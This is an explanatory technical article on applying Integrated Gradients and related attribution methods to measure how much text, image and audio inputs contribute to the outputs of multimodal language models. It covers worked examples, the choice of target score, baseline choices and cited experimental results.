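# Comparing text, image and audio contributions in multimodal language models with Integrated Gradients

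## Integrated Gradients and multimodal language models

Integrated Gradients (IG) divides a neural network's output among the parts of its input, giving each part a number for its contribution. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced it in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* and tested it on two image networks, two text networks and a chemistry network, each of which took a single kind of input. Multimodal language models generate text from images or audio as well as text. Their users often want to know how much the picture contributed compared with the words, which those first tests did not examine.

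A content moderator is one such user. Suppose a model flags a post as abusive, and the post consists of a photograph of a tumbleweed with the caption "look how many people love you". The moderator has to confirm or overturn the flag and wants to know whether the picture or the caption drove it. Kiela, Firooz and colleagues (2020) give this example in *The Hateful Memes Challenge* and point out that the picture and the caption are each harmless alone but mean in combination. The post would no longer be mean if the picture showed a crowd or the caption said "hate" instead of "love".

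Models can already moderate online content, but they leave many errors for people to catch. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul et al., 2026) tests several models on 4,000 real posts from the social network Bluesky. On a random sample of 1,000 posts, the best model reached an F1 score (a combined measure of missed violations and false alarms, where 1 is perfect) of 0.60, against 0.22 for Bluesky's own moderation system. The best model's precision was 0.55, so human annotators disagreed with nearly half of its flags. These figures are rough because the sample contained only about 27 violating posts, but a reviewer clearly has reason to ask what a flag is based on.

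A crude way to find out whether the picture or the text caused a model's output is to remove one of them. In *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?*, Selvanayagam and Kurti (2025) took 144 memes that OpenAI's GPT-4o mini had refused to process and sent each picture again without its text. They attributed the refusal to the picture if the model refused again, and to the text if it answered. This reasoning fails for the tumbleweed post, where the picture alone would pass, so the method would attribute the refusal to the caption even though the caption alone would pass too. Attribution methods such as IG aim to give finer detail by scoring every small part of both the picture and the caption.

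### How an image becomes tokens

A language model works on a sequence of tokens. Each token is one position in the sequence, and a vector called its embedding represents it. For text, a token is a word or a piece of a word, and the model looks up the embedding in a table. Images take a longer route, which Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, set out. A vision encoder, usually a network trained beforehand, turns the patches of the image into vectors $v_1, \dots, v_{T_v}$. A projector, often no more than a linear layer or a small network, maps each of these vectors into the space of the text embeddings. The results then join the text embeddings $e_1, \dots, e_{T_t}$ in a single sequence:

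$$x = [\,p_1, \dots, p_{T_v},\; e_1, \dots, e_{T_t}\,], \qquad p_i = \mathrm{proj}(v_i)$$

From here on, the same layers process both text and image tokens. Audio enters the same way, as a sequence of vectors from an audio encoder.

The number of image tokens varies a good deal between models. In the table, the figures for the open models LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL3.5 come from *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026), and those for Google's open model Gemma 3 come from *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). The figures for Claude and Gemini come from company documentation, Anthropic's *Vision* and Google's *Media resolution*.

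| Model | Image | Image tokens |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 336 × 336 pixels | 576 |
| InternVL3.5 | 448 × 448 pixels | 256 |
| Gemma 3 | 896 × 896 pixels | 256 |
| Claude | 1000 × 1000 pixels | 1,296 |
| Gemini 3 and 4 | default setting | about 1,120 |

An image token can represent more than one patch. Gemma 3 starts with 4,096 patches of 14 × 14 pixels and averages them into 256 tokens, so each token covers an area of 56 × 56 pixels. In LLaVA-1.5, the tumbleweed image takes up 576 positions and its caption has six words, or 96 image tokens per word.

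### Why a plain gradient fails

The gradient is the obvious tool for attribution because it measures how quickly the output changes when each number in the input changes slightly. In a linear model, each input contributes exactly its value times its coefficient, and the gradient is the natural substitute for that coefficient in a deep network.

The trouble is that a gradient only describes small changes around the actual input. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with a function of one variable,

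$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x),$$

where $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ equals $z$ when $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The function rises in step with $x$ until $x = 1$ and stays at 1 from there on. Going from $x = 0$ to $x = 2$ takes the output from 0 to 1, and $x$ is the only thing that changed. But at $x = 2$ the curve is flat, so the gradient is 0, and so is the attribution.

If the evidence in a post makes a model confident enough to flag it with a probability of 0.999, slightly weakening any one token will barely change that probability. The gradient of the probability will therefore be close to zero, even for the tokens that mattered most.

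### The IG formula

IG gets around the flat region by looking at the whole route to the input. It needs a target score $F$, the single number computed from the model's output that is up for explanation. For the tumbleweed post this could be the log-probability that the model answers "yes" when asked whether the post breaks the rules. It also needs a baseline $x'$, an uninformative input that stands for the absence of information. The score of the $i$-th number in the input is then

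$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the point inside the brackets moves along a straight line from the baseline to the input. The integral is the average gradient along that line, and the factor in front is the distance that coordinate $i$ moves. In the example above, with baseline 0 and input 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second half. The average is ½ and the distance is 2, so IG assigns $x$ a score of 1, which is the entire change in the output.

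In practice a program replaces the integral with a sum over $m$ evenly spaced points:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i) \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually approximated the integral to within 5%, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. Exact IG scores add up to the target score at the input minus the target score at the baseline (a property called completeness), so we can check whether a given number of steps is enough by comparing the sum of the computed scores with that difference.

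$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

With eight steps, the sum for the saturated function is 0.75 when it should be 1 (taking the slope at the kink as 0). With a hundred steps, it is 0.98. Some researchers use few steps with large models. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026), for example, applied IG with eight steps to a model that takes images and text. Eight may have been enough there, since a different model and a better integration rule can need fewer points, but one can confirm this only by running the completeness check.

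A token's embedding holds thousands of numbers, each with its own IG value. Adding them up gives the token's attribution score. Adding up the scores of all image tokens, signs included, gives the modality total of the image, where a modality is a kind of input. If only image and text tokens differ from the baseline, completeness carries over to the totals:

$$A_{\text{image}} + A_{\text{text}} = F(x) - F(x')$$

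IG is useful for comparing modalities mainly because each modality's total attribution is in the units of the target score, and the totals add up to the difference between the model's scores on the input and the baseline. Anyone can measure that difference by running the model twice.

### The axioms and their origin in cost sharing

Completeness is one of several properties, or axioms, that motivate the method. The others take a line each:

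- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and give different outputs, that feature gets a non-zero score. The plain gradient fails here.
- Dummy: a feature that never affects the output gets a score of zero.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every input get the same scores, however differently their builders wired them.
- Linearity: the scores for a weighted sum of two models are the weighted sum of their scores.
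- Symmetry: two interchangeable features with the same value, and the same baseline value, get the same score.

The formula predates deep learning. Economists know it as the Aumann-Shapley method, published in 1974, for sharing the cost of a joint project. In that setting, $F$ is the cost as a function of each participant's demand, and the baseline is zero demand. For each unit it demands, a participant pays the average marginal cost of its demand as all demands rise proportionally from zero to their actual levels. The charges add up exactly to the total cost, which is the completeness property.

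Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that IG is the only method that integrates gradients along a single path and respects symmetry. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that others later found counterexamples to this claim as stated, and they prove uniqueness from other sets of axioms instead. These results hold for any baseline and target score, so they don't determine which ones the analyst should use.

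The axioms also don't guarantee good results on large language models, and the evidence there is mixed. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) concludes that IG "performs poorly for LLMs". In its example, a path from all-zero embeddings passed through inputs unlike anything the model had seen in training. The gradients there were large, and early tokens received outsized scores that hid the word that determined the answer. In contrast, *GrAInS* (2025) used attribution scores on image and text tokens together to choose which ones should guide an adjustment to the model's internal activations, and IG gave better results overall than plain gradients or SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. The criticism in *Jacobian Scopes* concerns the path and its starting point, which an analyst can change.

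### An example by hand

Let $p$ be the strength of the evidence in the picture and $c$ the strength of the evidence in the caption, each running from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). Take the target score

$$F(p, c) = c + 2pc .$$

The caption is mildly suspicious by itself and more suspicious with the picture, but the picture alone does not raise the score. The score is 0 with neither and 3 with both.

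On the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), both variables equal $\alpha$. The gradient for the picture is $2c = 2\alpha$, which averages 1 over the line. The gradient for the caption is $1 + 2p = 1 + 2\alpha$, which averages 2. IG therefore attributes 1 to the picture and 2 to the caption, which add up to 3, as they should.

Two simpler methods give contributions that add up to more than the score of 3. Multiplying the gradient at the actual input by the input gives 2 for the picture and 3 for the caption, a total of 5. Removing one part at a time gives the same total, since the score falls by 2 without the picture and by 3 without the caption. Both methods count the joint term $2pc$ twice, while IG splits it evenly between the picture and the caption.

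### Shapley values

The Shapley value, also from cost sharing, is the main alternative for dividing an output. Treat the parts of the input as players who join one after another, and let $v(S)$ be the target score when only the players in $S$ are present and the rest are at their baseline. A player's Shapley value is the amount it adds on joining, averaged over all orders in which the players can join. With $n$ players,

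$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \,\not\ni\, i} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

A picture and a caption can be added in two orders, and the Shapley value of each is the average of what it adds. In the example above, the picture adds 0 if it comes first and 2 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 1. The caption adds 1 or 3, so its Shapley value is 2. These values match the IG scores, but the two methods don't always agree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). $x_1$ is the smaller of the two all along the straight line from baseline to input, so IG gives it the full score of 1 and $x_2$ a score of 0. The Shapley values are ½ each. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer somewhat subjective.

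In practice, the choice between Shapley values and IG often depends on how much computation they need. Exact Shapley values take four runs of the model when the players are two whole modalities, but 576 image tokens have $2^{576}$ possible combinations, so the analyst has to estimate the values from a sample. The number of steps IG needs does not depend directly on the number of tokens.

### Deletion and insertion tests

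An attribution is faithful if it reflects what the model's output depends on. The usual tests take the tokens in order of their attribution scores, highest first. A deletion test removes them in batches and tracks how fast the output falls. An insertion test starts with the tokens removed and restores them in the same order, tracking how fast the output recovers. In *Tracing the Evidence*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) track the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to the tokens of its original response, and summarise each curve by the area under it. A faithful ranking should have a small area for deletion and a large one for insertion. They run the tests on image tokens alone and on image and text tokens ranked together.

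In the hand-worked example, IG ranks the caption first. Deleting the caption first drops the score from 3 to 0 immediately, whereas deleting the picture first drops it to 1 and then to 0. Inserting the caption first raises the score from 0 to 1 and then to 3, whereas inserting the picture first leaves it at 0 until the caption is added. Both tests support the IG ranking.

Sundararajan and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that the output in these tests may drop because the altered input is unlike anything in the training data. A more important limit for comparing modalities is that the tests depend only on how the scores rank the tokens. Scores of 2 and 1 produce the same curves as scores of 200 and 1, so a good result does little to show whether a picture with the score of 1 contributed a third of the total or half a percent.

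### What makes modalities hard to compare

A black image is a valid picture that shows nothing, but text has no equally natural blank. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* pairs a black image with padding tokens, the filler that models use to even out the length of texts. The choice of baseline can change the result a lot. Suppose that in the example by hand the black image is not quite neutral and leaves $p$ at 0.5. The baseline score is still 0, because the caption is absent. But the picture's total drops from 1 to 0.5 and the caption's rises from 2 to 2.5, so the picture's share falls from a third to a sixth. Completeness holds in both cases, so we cannot use it to tell which baseline is better.

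Differences in scale and token count are a separate problem. Image and text embeddings can differ in their typical norm. With a zero baseline, IG shrinks both kinds of embedding by the same factor along the path, but the two need not lose their influence on the model at the same rate. A difference in units alone would be harmless, because affine scale invariance, one of the axioms that Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use, means that re-expressing an input in other units leaves the scores unchanged.

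Differences in token counts can favor either text or images, depending on how the analyst uses the scores. When tokens are ranked individually, image evidence spread over hundreds of patches can rank below a few words. Yuan and colleagues give an example in which a model correctly counts two dogs in a picture, but two existing attribution methods (neither of them IG) place no image patch among the ten highest-scoring tokens. Option letters and punctuation fill much of the list. Summing absolute values favors the image. If 576 image tokens have scores that alternate between +0.01 and −0.01, their signed total is zero, but their absolute values add up to 5.76.

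A cross-modal interaction is the part of the output that appears only when two modalities are present together. How common such interactions are depends on the material. Kiela and colleagues built their development and test sets so that 40% of the memes are hateful only through the combination of text and image. *RuleSafe-VL* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,166 moderation cases based on platform policies, of which only 2.5% can be decided from the text and image together but not from either alone.

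Separate IG totals for the picture and caption cannot show whether the two interact. For example, the target scores $p + c$ and $2pc$ both equal 2 when both parts are present ($p = c = 1$), and IG assigns 1 to the picture and 1 to the caption in each case. But removing the picture halves the first score and reduces the second to zero. A moderator reviewing the tumbleweed post would mostly want to know which of these cases applies.

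## Choosing the output to explain when the model writes text

IG attributes a single number, but a model that writes text scores every token in its vocabulary at every position. The analyst has to reduce these scores to one target score. This choice can change the image's share of the credit for the same answer from a fifth to all of it.

### From a logit to a whole answer

The raw score of a vocabulary entry $w$ is its logit $z_w$. The softmax function turns the logits at one position into probabilities, and the logarithm of a probability is

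$$\log p(w) = z_w - \log \sum_{v} e^{z_v} .$$

The logit of the chosen token is the simplest target, but only differences between logits affect what the model writes. If a caption raises every logit by 5, the probabilities don't change, yet IG on the logit gives the caption a score of 5. IG on the log-probability gives it a score of 0, because the log-probability is the logit minus the log of the sum of all the exponentiated logits, and both terms rise by 5. Log-probabilities are also easier to interpret, because an increase of 0.69 means that the token has become twice as likely.

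Most answers have several tokens. The log-probability of a fixed answer $y = (y_1, \dots, y_n)$ is the sum

$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the answer tokens before position $t$. The analyst feeds the finished answer back in, and the model scores all of its tokens in one run. The answer has to stay fixed because the model might write something else at the baseline, and the scores there would then refer to different words.

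IG satisfies the linearity axiom, so a single run on this sum covers the whole answer. Running IG on each token separately and adding the results gives the same totals but takes far more computation. *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts the time for IG at more than 10 hours for one output of 5,000 tokens.

The sum counts every token, including those that depend little on the picture. Xing, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?*, asked LLaVA-1.5 who had painted a picture. It named Leonardo da Vinci, but when the picture was fully blurred it named Van Gogh. They then measured the probability of each token in the original answer with the blurred picture. Words such as "was" and "by" kept nearly the same probability, and so did the later tokens of "Leonardo da Vinci", which are easy to predict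 once the name has begun.

Xing and colleagues therefore add up only the token log-probabilities that fall by more than a threshold when they blur the image. This suits their goal of drawing a heatmap over the image, but it would bias a comparison of modalities toward the image, because the target contains only image-dependent tokens.

### Contrasting two answers

*GrAInS* uses the difference between a preferred and a dispreferred answer as its target:

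$$F(x) = \log P(y_{\text{preferred}} \mid x) - \log P(y_{\text{dispreferred}} \mid x)$$

If both answers are single tokens at the same position, the softmax term cancels and $F$ is simply the difference between two logits.

A contrast can move credit from the text to the image. Suppose a model sees a photograph of a traffic light with the question "Is the light red or green? Answer in one word." Let $t$ be the strength of the text and $p$ the strength of the picture, each running from 0 to 1, and let

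$$\log P(\text{red}) = -6 + 4t + p, \qquad \log P(\text{green}) = -6 + 4t - 3p .$$

The question makes both color words much more likely, and the picture decides between them. IG gives these totals:

| Target score | Text total | Image total | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| log P(red) | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| log P(green) | 4 | −3 | 1 |
| log P(red) − log P(green) | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The image receives 20% of the credit for the log-probability of "red" and 100% of the credit for the contrast between "red" and "green". Both figures are correct. The first helps explain why the model wrote "red" rather than any other word in its vocabulary, most of which would make no sense as an answer, while the second explains only why it chose "red" over "green".

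The attributions depend on which alternative answer is used for the contrast. If the dispreferred answer were "banana", with a log-probability of −12 whatever the input, the text would get 4 and the image 1, the same as without a contrast. For the tumbleweed post, the natural contrast is "yes" against "no". The instruction to answer yes or no then loses most of its credit, but the caption keeps its credit because it helps decide between the two answers.

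Some evidence suggests that contrasts pick out more useful tokens, though the effect is modest. *GrAInS* tested this on SPA-VL, a safety dataset that pairs each image and question with a better and a worse response. With steering based on the contrast, LLaVA-1.6-7B preferred the better response in 48.35% of cases, compared with 47.32% with steering based on the plain log-probability and 40.24% without steering. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the corresponding figures were 58.90%, 57.19% and 53.21%.

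The comparison of IG with other gradient methods used only text. Llama-3.1-8B's average accuracy over three tasks was 50.08% without steering. Steering raised it to 59.75% with tokens chosen by IG, 58.17% with SmoothGrad, 55.36% with plain gradients and 52.81% with random tokens. These figures measure how well the steering worked, so they are only indirect evidence about the attributions.

*GrAInS* ran IG with only five steps on most models and ten on Gemma-3-12B. That may be enough to find the top 20 tokens, which is all the method needs for images, but the totals for each modality would still need the completeness check.

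The top 20 tokens also roughly show how the balance between modalities varies across SPA-VL. In 31.42% of samples, fewer than a fifth of these tokens came from the image (text-dominant). In 26.15%, more than four fifths did (vision-dominant), and the remaining 42.43% were mixed. These categories are based on token counts, not shares of the attribution. In a prompt with 576 image tokens and 30 text tokens, 20 tokens drawn at random would include about 19 from the image, so random scores would make almost every sample vision-dominant. The observed split suggests that individual text tokens often score higher than individual image patches.

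### When the model uses the image

A model's reliance on the image also changes from word to word within an answer. In *Attending to Multimodal Generation One Token at a Time*, Gupta, Gandhi and Tapaswi (2026) gave four open models a photograph of a fruit and an unrelated math puzzle. The models had to reply in the form "The fruit in the image is ... The answer to the math puzzle is ...". At each step, the researchers measured attention, the weights that determine how much the current position draws on each earlier one.

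Attention to the image peaked at the name of the fruit, and attention to the puzzle peaked at the numerical answer. Attention to the instruction rose at the start and again when the model moved from the fruit to the puzzle. Attention to the model's earlier output grew steadily throughout.

High attention doesn't prove that a token matters. In some of the models, the marker at the start of the input received about 30% of the attention, yet accuracy did not fall when Gupta and colleagues blocked it. They therefore used blocking to test the other patterns. The table shows how often (in %) the models named the right fruit when the researchers cut off the image at different moments.

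| Model | No blocking | Blocking at the fruit's name | Blocking during "The fruit in the image is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision 0.5B | 65.1 | 31.1 | 69.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 64.9 | 15.0 | 70.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 64.8 | 37.3 | 65.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 65.3 | 28.5 | 69.5 |

Accuracy stayed above zero because the models could produce answers in other ways. LLaVA-OneVision 7B defaulted to common fruits such as apples and bananas. The smallest model used nouns from the puzzle, answering that the fruit was "money". The Qwen models' output sometimes stated that there was no fruit, or gave the right one later in the sentence.

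Blocking the instruction just as the model turned to the puzzle cut the share of replies that answered the puzzle from 83.9% to 0.2% in LLaVA-OneVision 7B, and from 84.2% to 1.2% in Qwen2.5-VL 3B. Blocking the earlier output throughout made the models repeat themselves ("the fruit the fruit"), and almost none of their replies reached an answer.

A modality share for the whole reply therefore mixes parts that depend on very different inputs. An analyst who wants to know why the model wrote "strawberry" should use that word alone as the target.

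The experiment also shows that image information travels through text positions. When Gupta and colleagues blocked only the direct link from the image to the position that writes the fruit's name, LLaVA-OneVision 7B was right 33.4% of the time. When they blocked the links from the image to every position after the image, its accuracy fell to 15.0%. Qwen2.5-VL 7B's accuracy fell from 46.7% to 28.5% in the same comparison, but the two smaller models did not show this pattern.

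### How earlier words absorb the credit

IG can follow image information through text positions within a single run of the model, because gradients flow back through every layer, but it can't follow that information through the choice of a word. If the model writes "The picture shows a tumbleweed, so the caption is sarcastic" before it answers "yes", the word "tumbleweed" re-enters the model as an ordinary input embedding, with no gradient connecting it to the picture.

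Let $d$ be the strength of this written description and $p$ that of the picture, each equal to 1 when present and 0 when absent, and let the target score for "yes" be $F = p + 3d$. If the description counts as an input with its own baseline, Integrated Gradients attributes 3 to the description and 1 to the picture. If the analyst keeps the description fixed, the baseline score is 3 and the picture still gets 1. But if the analyst removed the picture and let the model write a new answer, the description would probably disappear too, and the score would then fall by 4.

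Pan and colleagues measured this effect in a text-only model, Qwen-3 8B, on a task that requires finding several facts in a long document. They used AttnLRP, a method that passes relevance backward through the layers. As the reasoning grew longer, the share of attribution that went to the model's own reasoning tokens rose from about 80% to over 90%. Longer reasoning also made it harder to tell which parts of the input mattered: when only input tokens were ranked, the proportion of key tokens in the top 10% fell from 26% to below 10%.

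Using the log-probability of the whole response restores some of the attribution to the picture, because it sums over every word, including "tumbleweed", which depends on the picture. However, it gives equal weight to words that had no bearing on the verdict.

### Subtracting the influence of earlier words

One remedy is to estimate what the earlier words contribute to an image heatmap and subtract it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs*, give the example of a model that mentions a plate and then a fork. The heatmap for "fork" also lights up areas that belong to "plate". Their method corrects this in four steps:

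1. For the word to be explained, multiply the final vector at each image position by the output weights for that word, and keep the positive values. This gives a raw map $A$.
2. Make such a map for every earlier word in the prompt and answer. Average them into a context map $E$, giving more weight to words that are more closely related to the target and none to copies of the target itself.
3. Find the factor $s$ that makes $sE$ as close as possible to $A$ (by least squares), and subtract: $A - sE$.
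4. Smooth out isolated spikes with a filter and drop the negative values.

Suppose the raw map for "fork" gives 3 to the plate patch and 4 to the fork patch, and the context map gives them 6 and 0. Then $s = 0.5$, and the subtraction correctly leaves 0 for the plate patch and 4 for the fork patch. If the context map gives the fork patch 2 instead of 0, $s$ becomes 0.65 and the fork patch keeps only 2.7. The method can therefore remove real evidence that two words share.

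The method uses no gradients. On captions from the COCO image collection, it raised a combined overlap score from 30.14 to 39.1 out of 100. The score is higher for maps that match hand-drawn object outlines and stay dark for words like "the". It measures whether a map looks right to people, not whether it is faithful. Li and colleagues avoided deletion tests because changing the input changes the text the model generates, but scoring a fixed answer solves that problem.

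Liang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution*, also subtract a fitted context map without using gradients, but they weight the earlier words in the opposite way. They compare the model's most likely next words at each earlier position with those at the target position, and give more weight to positions where the lists overlap less. They reason that the maps of related words probably contain evidence for the target, which the subtraction should not remove.

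They also average the maps from several transformed versions of the image, so the result depends less on where the patch boundaries fall. Together, the two changes raised the score on COCO captions from 39.10 to 44.45. Because the gain comes from both, we can't tell from it which earlier words to subtract.

Neither method can show how much the picture contributed compared with the text, because subtracting a fitted map and dropping negative values breaks completeness.

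### Weighting the words of a response

Shen (2025), in *GLIMPSE*, explains a whole response by giving some of its words more weight than others. This method does use gradients. For each generated token $t$, it multiplies the attention weights by the positive part of their gradients and combines the results across layers. This gives a relevance score $R(t, i)$ for every input token $i$. The score for an image patch is then a weighted average:

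$$\text{score}(i) = \sum_t \beta_t \, R(t, i), \qquad \beta_t = \frac{p_t \, a_t}{\sum_k p_k \, a_k}$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability the model gave to token $t$, and $a_t$ is the average relevance of the prompt to that token. A token therefore counts most when the model gave it a high probability and it is closely tied to the prompt.

In tests with Qwen2.5-VL 32B, the resulting heatmaps had a rank correlation of 0.250 with maps of where people looked for the answer, compared with 0.171 for the best competing method. In the deletion test, where lower is better, removing the top 30% of patches gave an area under the curve of 0.617, compared with 0.719 for the best competing method. Shen did not include IG in either comparison.

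The weights have two drawbacks for comparing modalities. For the prompt, Shen replaces $a_t$ with the average relevance of the image, so the image and prompt scores emphasize different words of the response. Weighting by confidence also plays down errors. In one example, the model wrongly listed noodles among the foods in a picture, and the low probability of "noodles" reduced its influence on the final map, even though a reviewer might want that word in particular explained.

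An analyst could apply the same idea to IG by using $\sum_t \beta_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ as the target. Completeness still holds if the analyst sets the weights $\beta_t$ in advance and uses the same ones for both modalities.

### Tracing credit back through the reasoning

FlashTrace, the method that Pan and colleagues propose, takes the credit that lands on reasoning tokens and passes it further back. It uses no gradients. Instead, it estimates how much each token's contribution adds to the size of the vectors at the target positions. The procedure has three steps:

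1. Attribute the final answer to everything before it. The input tokens receive scores $w^{(0)}$, and the reasoning tokens together receive a share $\rho_0$.
2. Treat the reasoning tokens as a new target, each weighted by its score from step 1, and attribute that target in turn. The input tokens now receive scores $w^{(1)}$.
3. Add the two: $w = w^{(0)} + \rho_0 \, w^{(1)}$.

Suppose the first pass gives 0.02 to the picture, 0.08 to the caption and 0.90 to the reasoning, and the second pass gives 0.4 to the picture, 0.1 to the caption and 0.5 to the reasoning itself. The picture then gets 0.02 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.38 and the caption gets 0.08 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.17, so the picture's share of the credit given to the inputs rises from 20% to 69%. The other 0.45 stays with the reasoning unless the analyst adds more passes, but Pan and colleagues found one extra pass sufficient in their experiments.

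On tasks where the model had to track variables through a long text, FlashTrace placed 51% to 76% of the key tokens in the top 10%, while no other method exceeded 26%. On the hardest retrieval task, it found fewer than 8%. It took under 20 seconds for an output of 5,000 tokens because it handles all the target tokens in one pass.

*DeltaTrace* (2026) is closer to IG. It measures how much the log-probability of a fixed response changes when the context is masked, and divides that change into signed contributions from the masked tokens. It uses the slope between the masked and actual values at each operation in the network, instead of averaging gradients along a path as IG does. On tests that hide a fact in a long text, it found 5.67 to 24.33 percentage points more of the relevant tokens than FlashTrace.

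Both methods were built for text, and good results on text may not carry over to images. FlashTrace was one of the two methods that ranked the image patches too low in the example of the two dogs. Yuan and colleagues instead add up all the paths through the reasoning tokens. In another example, this moved the patch showing an officer's cap from 164th to 2nd out of 176.

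## Baselines for text and images

An IG score is relative to a baseline. If the baseline for the tumbleweed post is a black picture and an empty caption, the scores explain why the model flags the post more readily than a blank one. If the baseline picture is a photograph of a crowd, the scores explain how the model's output for the post differs from its output with that photograph. Each modality needs its own baseline, and for audio the usual candidate is silence.

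Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the baseline has a target score near zero, so that the attribution scores add up to approximately the output, and that it carries no signal. A near-zero score is not enough because a tiny, carefully designed change to a photograph of a microscope can bring a network's score for "elephant" to zero while the image still shows a microscope.

The rule that the model's output should be near zero at the baseline makes sense for probabilities but not for log-probabilities, where 0 means a probability of 1. For log-probabilities, a better check is whether the possible answers are about equally likely at the baseline. For the tumbleweed post, "yes" and "no" should have about the same log-probability.

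### Image baselines

Black is a common baseline for images. Its main fault is that black pixels get zero attribution, because the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ in the IG formula is zero for them. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) gives the example of a killer whale whose black parts get no credit. White, or any other single color, has the same problem with pixels of that color.

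*Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) rejects the black baseline for skin-cancer images because black is strongly associated with melanoma, and the lesion itself would get almost no attribution. If a black image looks like a lesion to the model, it is not a neutral baseline, and using it would also lower the image's total attribution.

The main alternatives have faults of their own:

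- The maximum-distance baseline gives each pixel the value farthest from its actual one. Every pixel can then get credit, but the baseline contains a lot of information about the original picture.
- A blurred copy keeps the rough layout and colors, so IG mostly credits edges and fine detail. *Attribution in Scale and Space* (2020) starts from a blurred picture and gradually sharpens it, which requires enough blur at the start to remove all the information.
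- Random noise matches some pixels by chance, and those get no credit. Averaging over several noise images helps, but *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) points out that noise is as much of an outlier to the model as a black picture.
- The mean or median of many images is less arbitrary than a single color, but IG still ignores any pixel that happens to match it.

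Another option is to use real images as baselines and average the results. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) calls this expected gradients. If $D$ is the collection of images, then

$$\phi_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D}\big[\mathrm{IG}_i(x; x')\big], \qquad \sum_i \phi_i(x) = F(x) - \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D}\big[F(x')\big].$$

Averaging over random pictures as baselines avoids automatically giving any one color zero attribution, but it needs more samples and compares the picture with typical pictures rather than with no picture. This can be a problem when the caption is held fixed, because the random picture can change what the post means. With the caption "look how many people love you", a crowd makes the post friendly and an empty street makes it mean, so the baseline score averages over both meanings.

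Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, found a trade-off among the usual baselines. Those that removed more information from a picture also made it less like the images the classifier was trained on. The classifier still confidently assigned a class to most of the pure baseline images. They propose searching for an image that brings all the features in the model's second-to-last layer to zero, so each model gets its own baseline.

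Blank pictures can also affect multimodal language models. In *Real Images, Worse Judgments*, five such models rated the concreteness of about 2,000 English words from 1 to 5. The task concerned only the word, so a neutral picture should have made no difference. The table gives the models' root mean square error against human ratings.

| Model | No image | White image | Noise image |
|---|---|---|---|
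| Gemma 3 | 0.745 | 0.933 | 1.187 |
| InternVL3 | 0.883 | 0.996 | 1.700 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 1.377 | 1.356 | 1.358 |
| Pixtral | 1.138 | 0.925 | 1.105 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.984 | 1.085 | 1.022 |

Noise nearly doubled InternVL3's error, but photographs chosen to match the words reduced it to about 0.8. The white image made Pixtral more accurate. The table reports errors rather than ratings, so the outputs may have shifted more than it shows.

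When Qwen2.5-VL rated the word "nature", for example, IG with a black baseline assigned 0.2% of the attribution (in absolute values) to a white image, 4.5% to noise, and 7.8% and 9.9% to two photographs. Noise contains no information about nature, yet it received more than half as much attribution as one of the photographs. This is only one word, but an analyst can easily run the same check by replacing the real picture with an uninformative one and measuring its share of the attribution.

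### Text baselines

For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend the all-zero embedding as the baseline. It is not a valid input, but they argue that training tends to give unimportant words embeddings close to zero, so the zero embedding can represent a word with no importance.

*Jacobian Scopes* argues that a path from zero gives early tokens too much credit, but its benchmark suggests that the severity of this problem depends on the model. The benchmark replaces a passage's highest-ranked tokens with padding and measures the change in the log-probability of the correct final word, so lower scores are better. On LAMBADA passages, IG with a zero baseline scored −0.77 for Llama-3.2 3B, much worse than the −1.32 for gradient times input. The two methods were practically tied for Qwen2.5 3B, at −1.80 and −1.81, and both scored −0.51 for Gemma 3 4B. The benchmark ranked tokens by the length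 of their IG vectors and not by signed sums, so it is only weak evidence about modality totals.

Padding tokens are at least part of the vocabulary, but *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) argues that the padding embedding is untrained, so it could lie close to some words by accident. In Qwen models, the padding token also marks the end of a text, according to *Jacobian Scopes*, so a sequence of padding tokens is not necessarily neutral.

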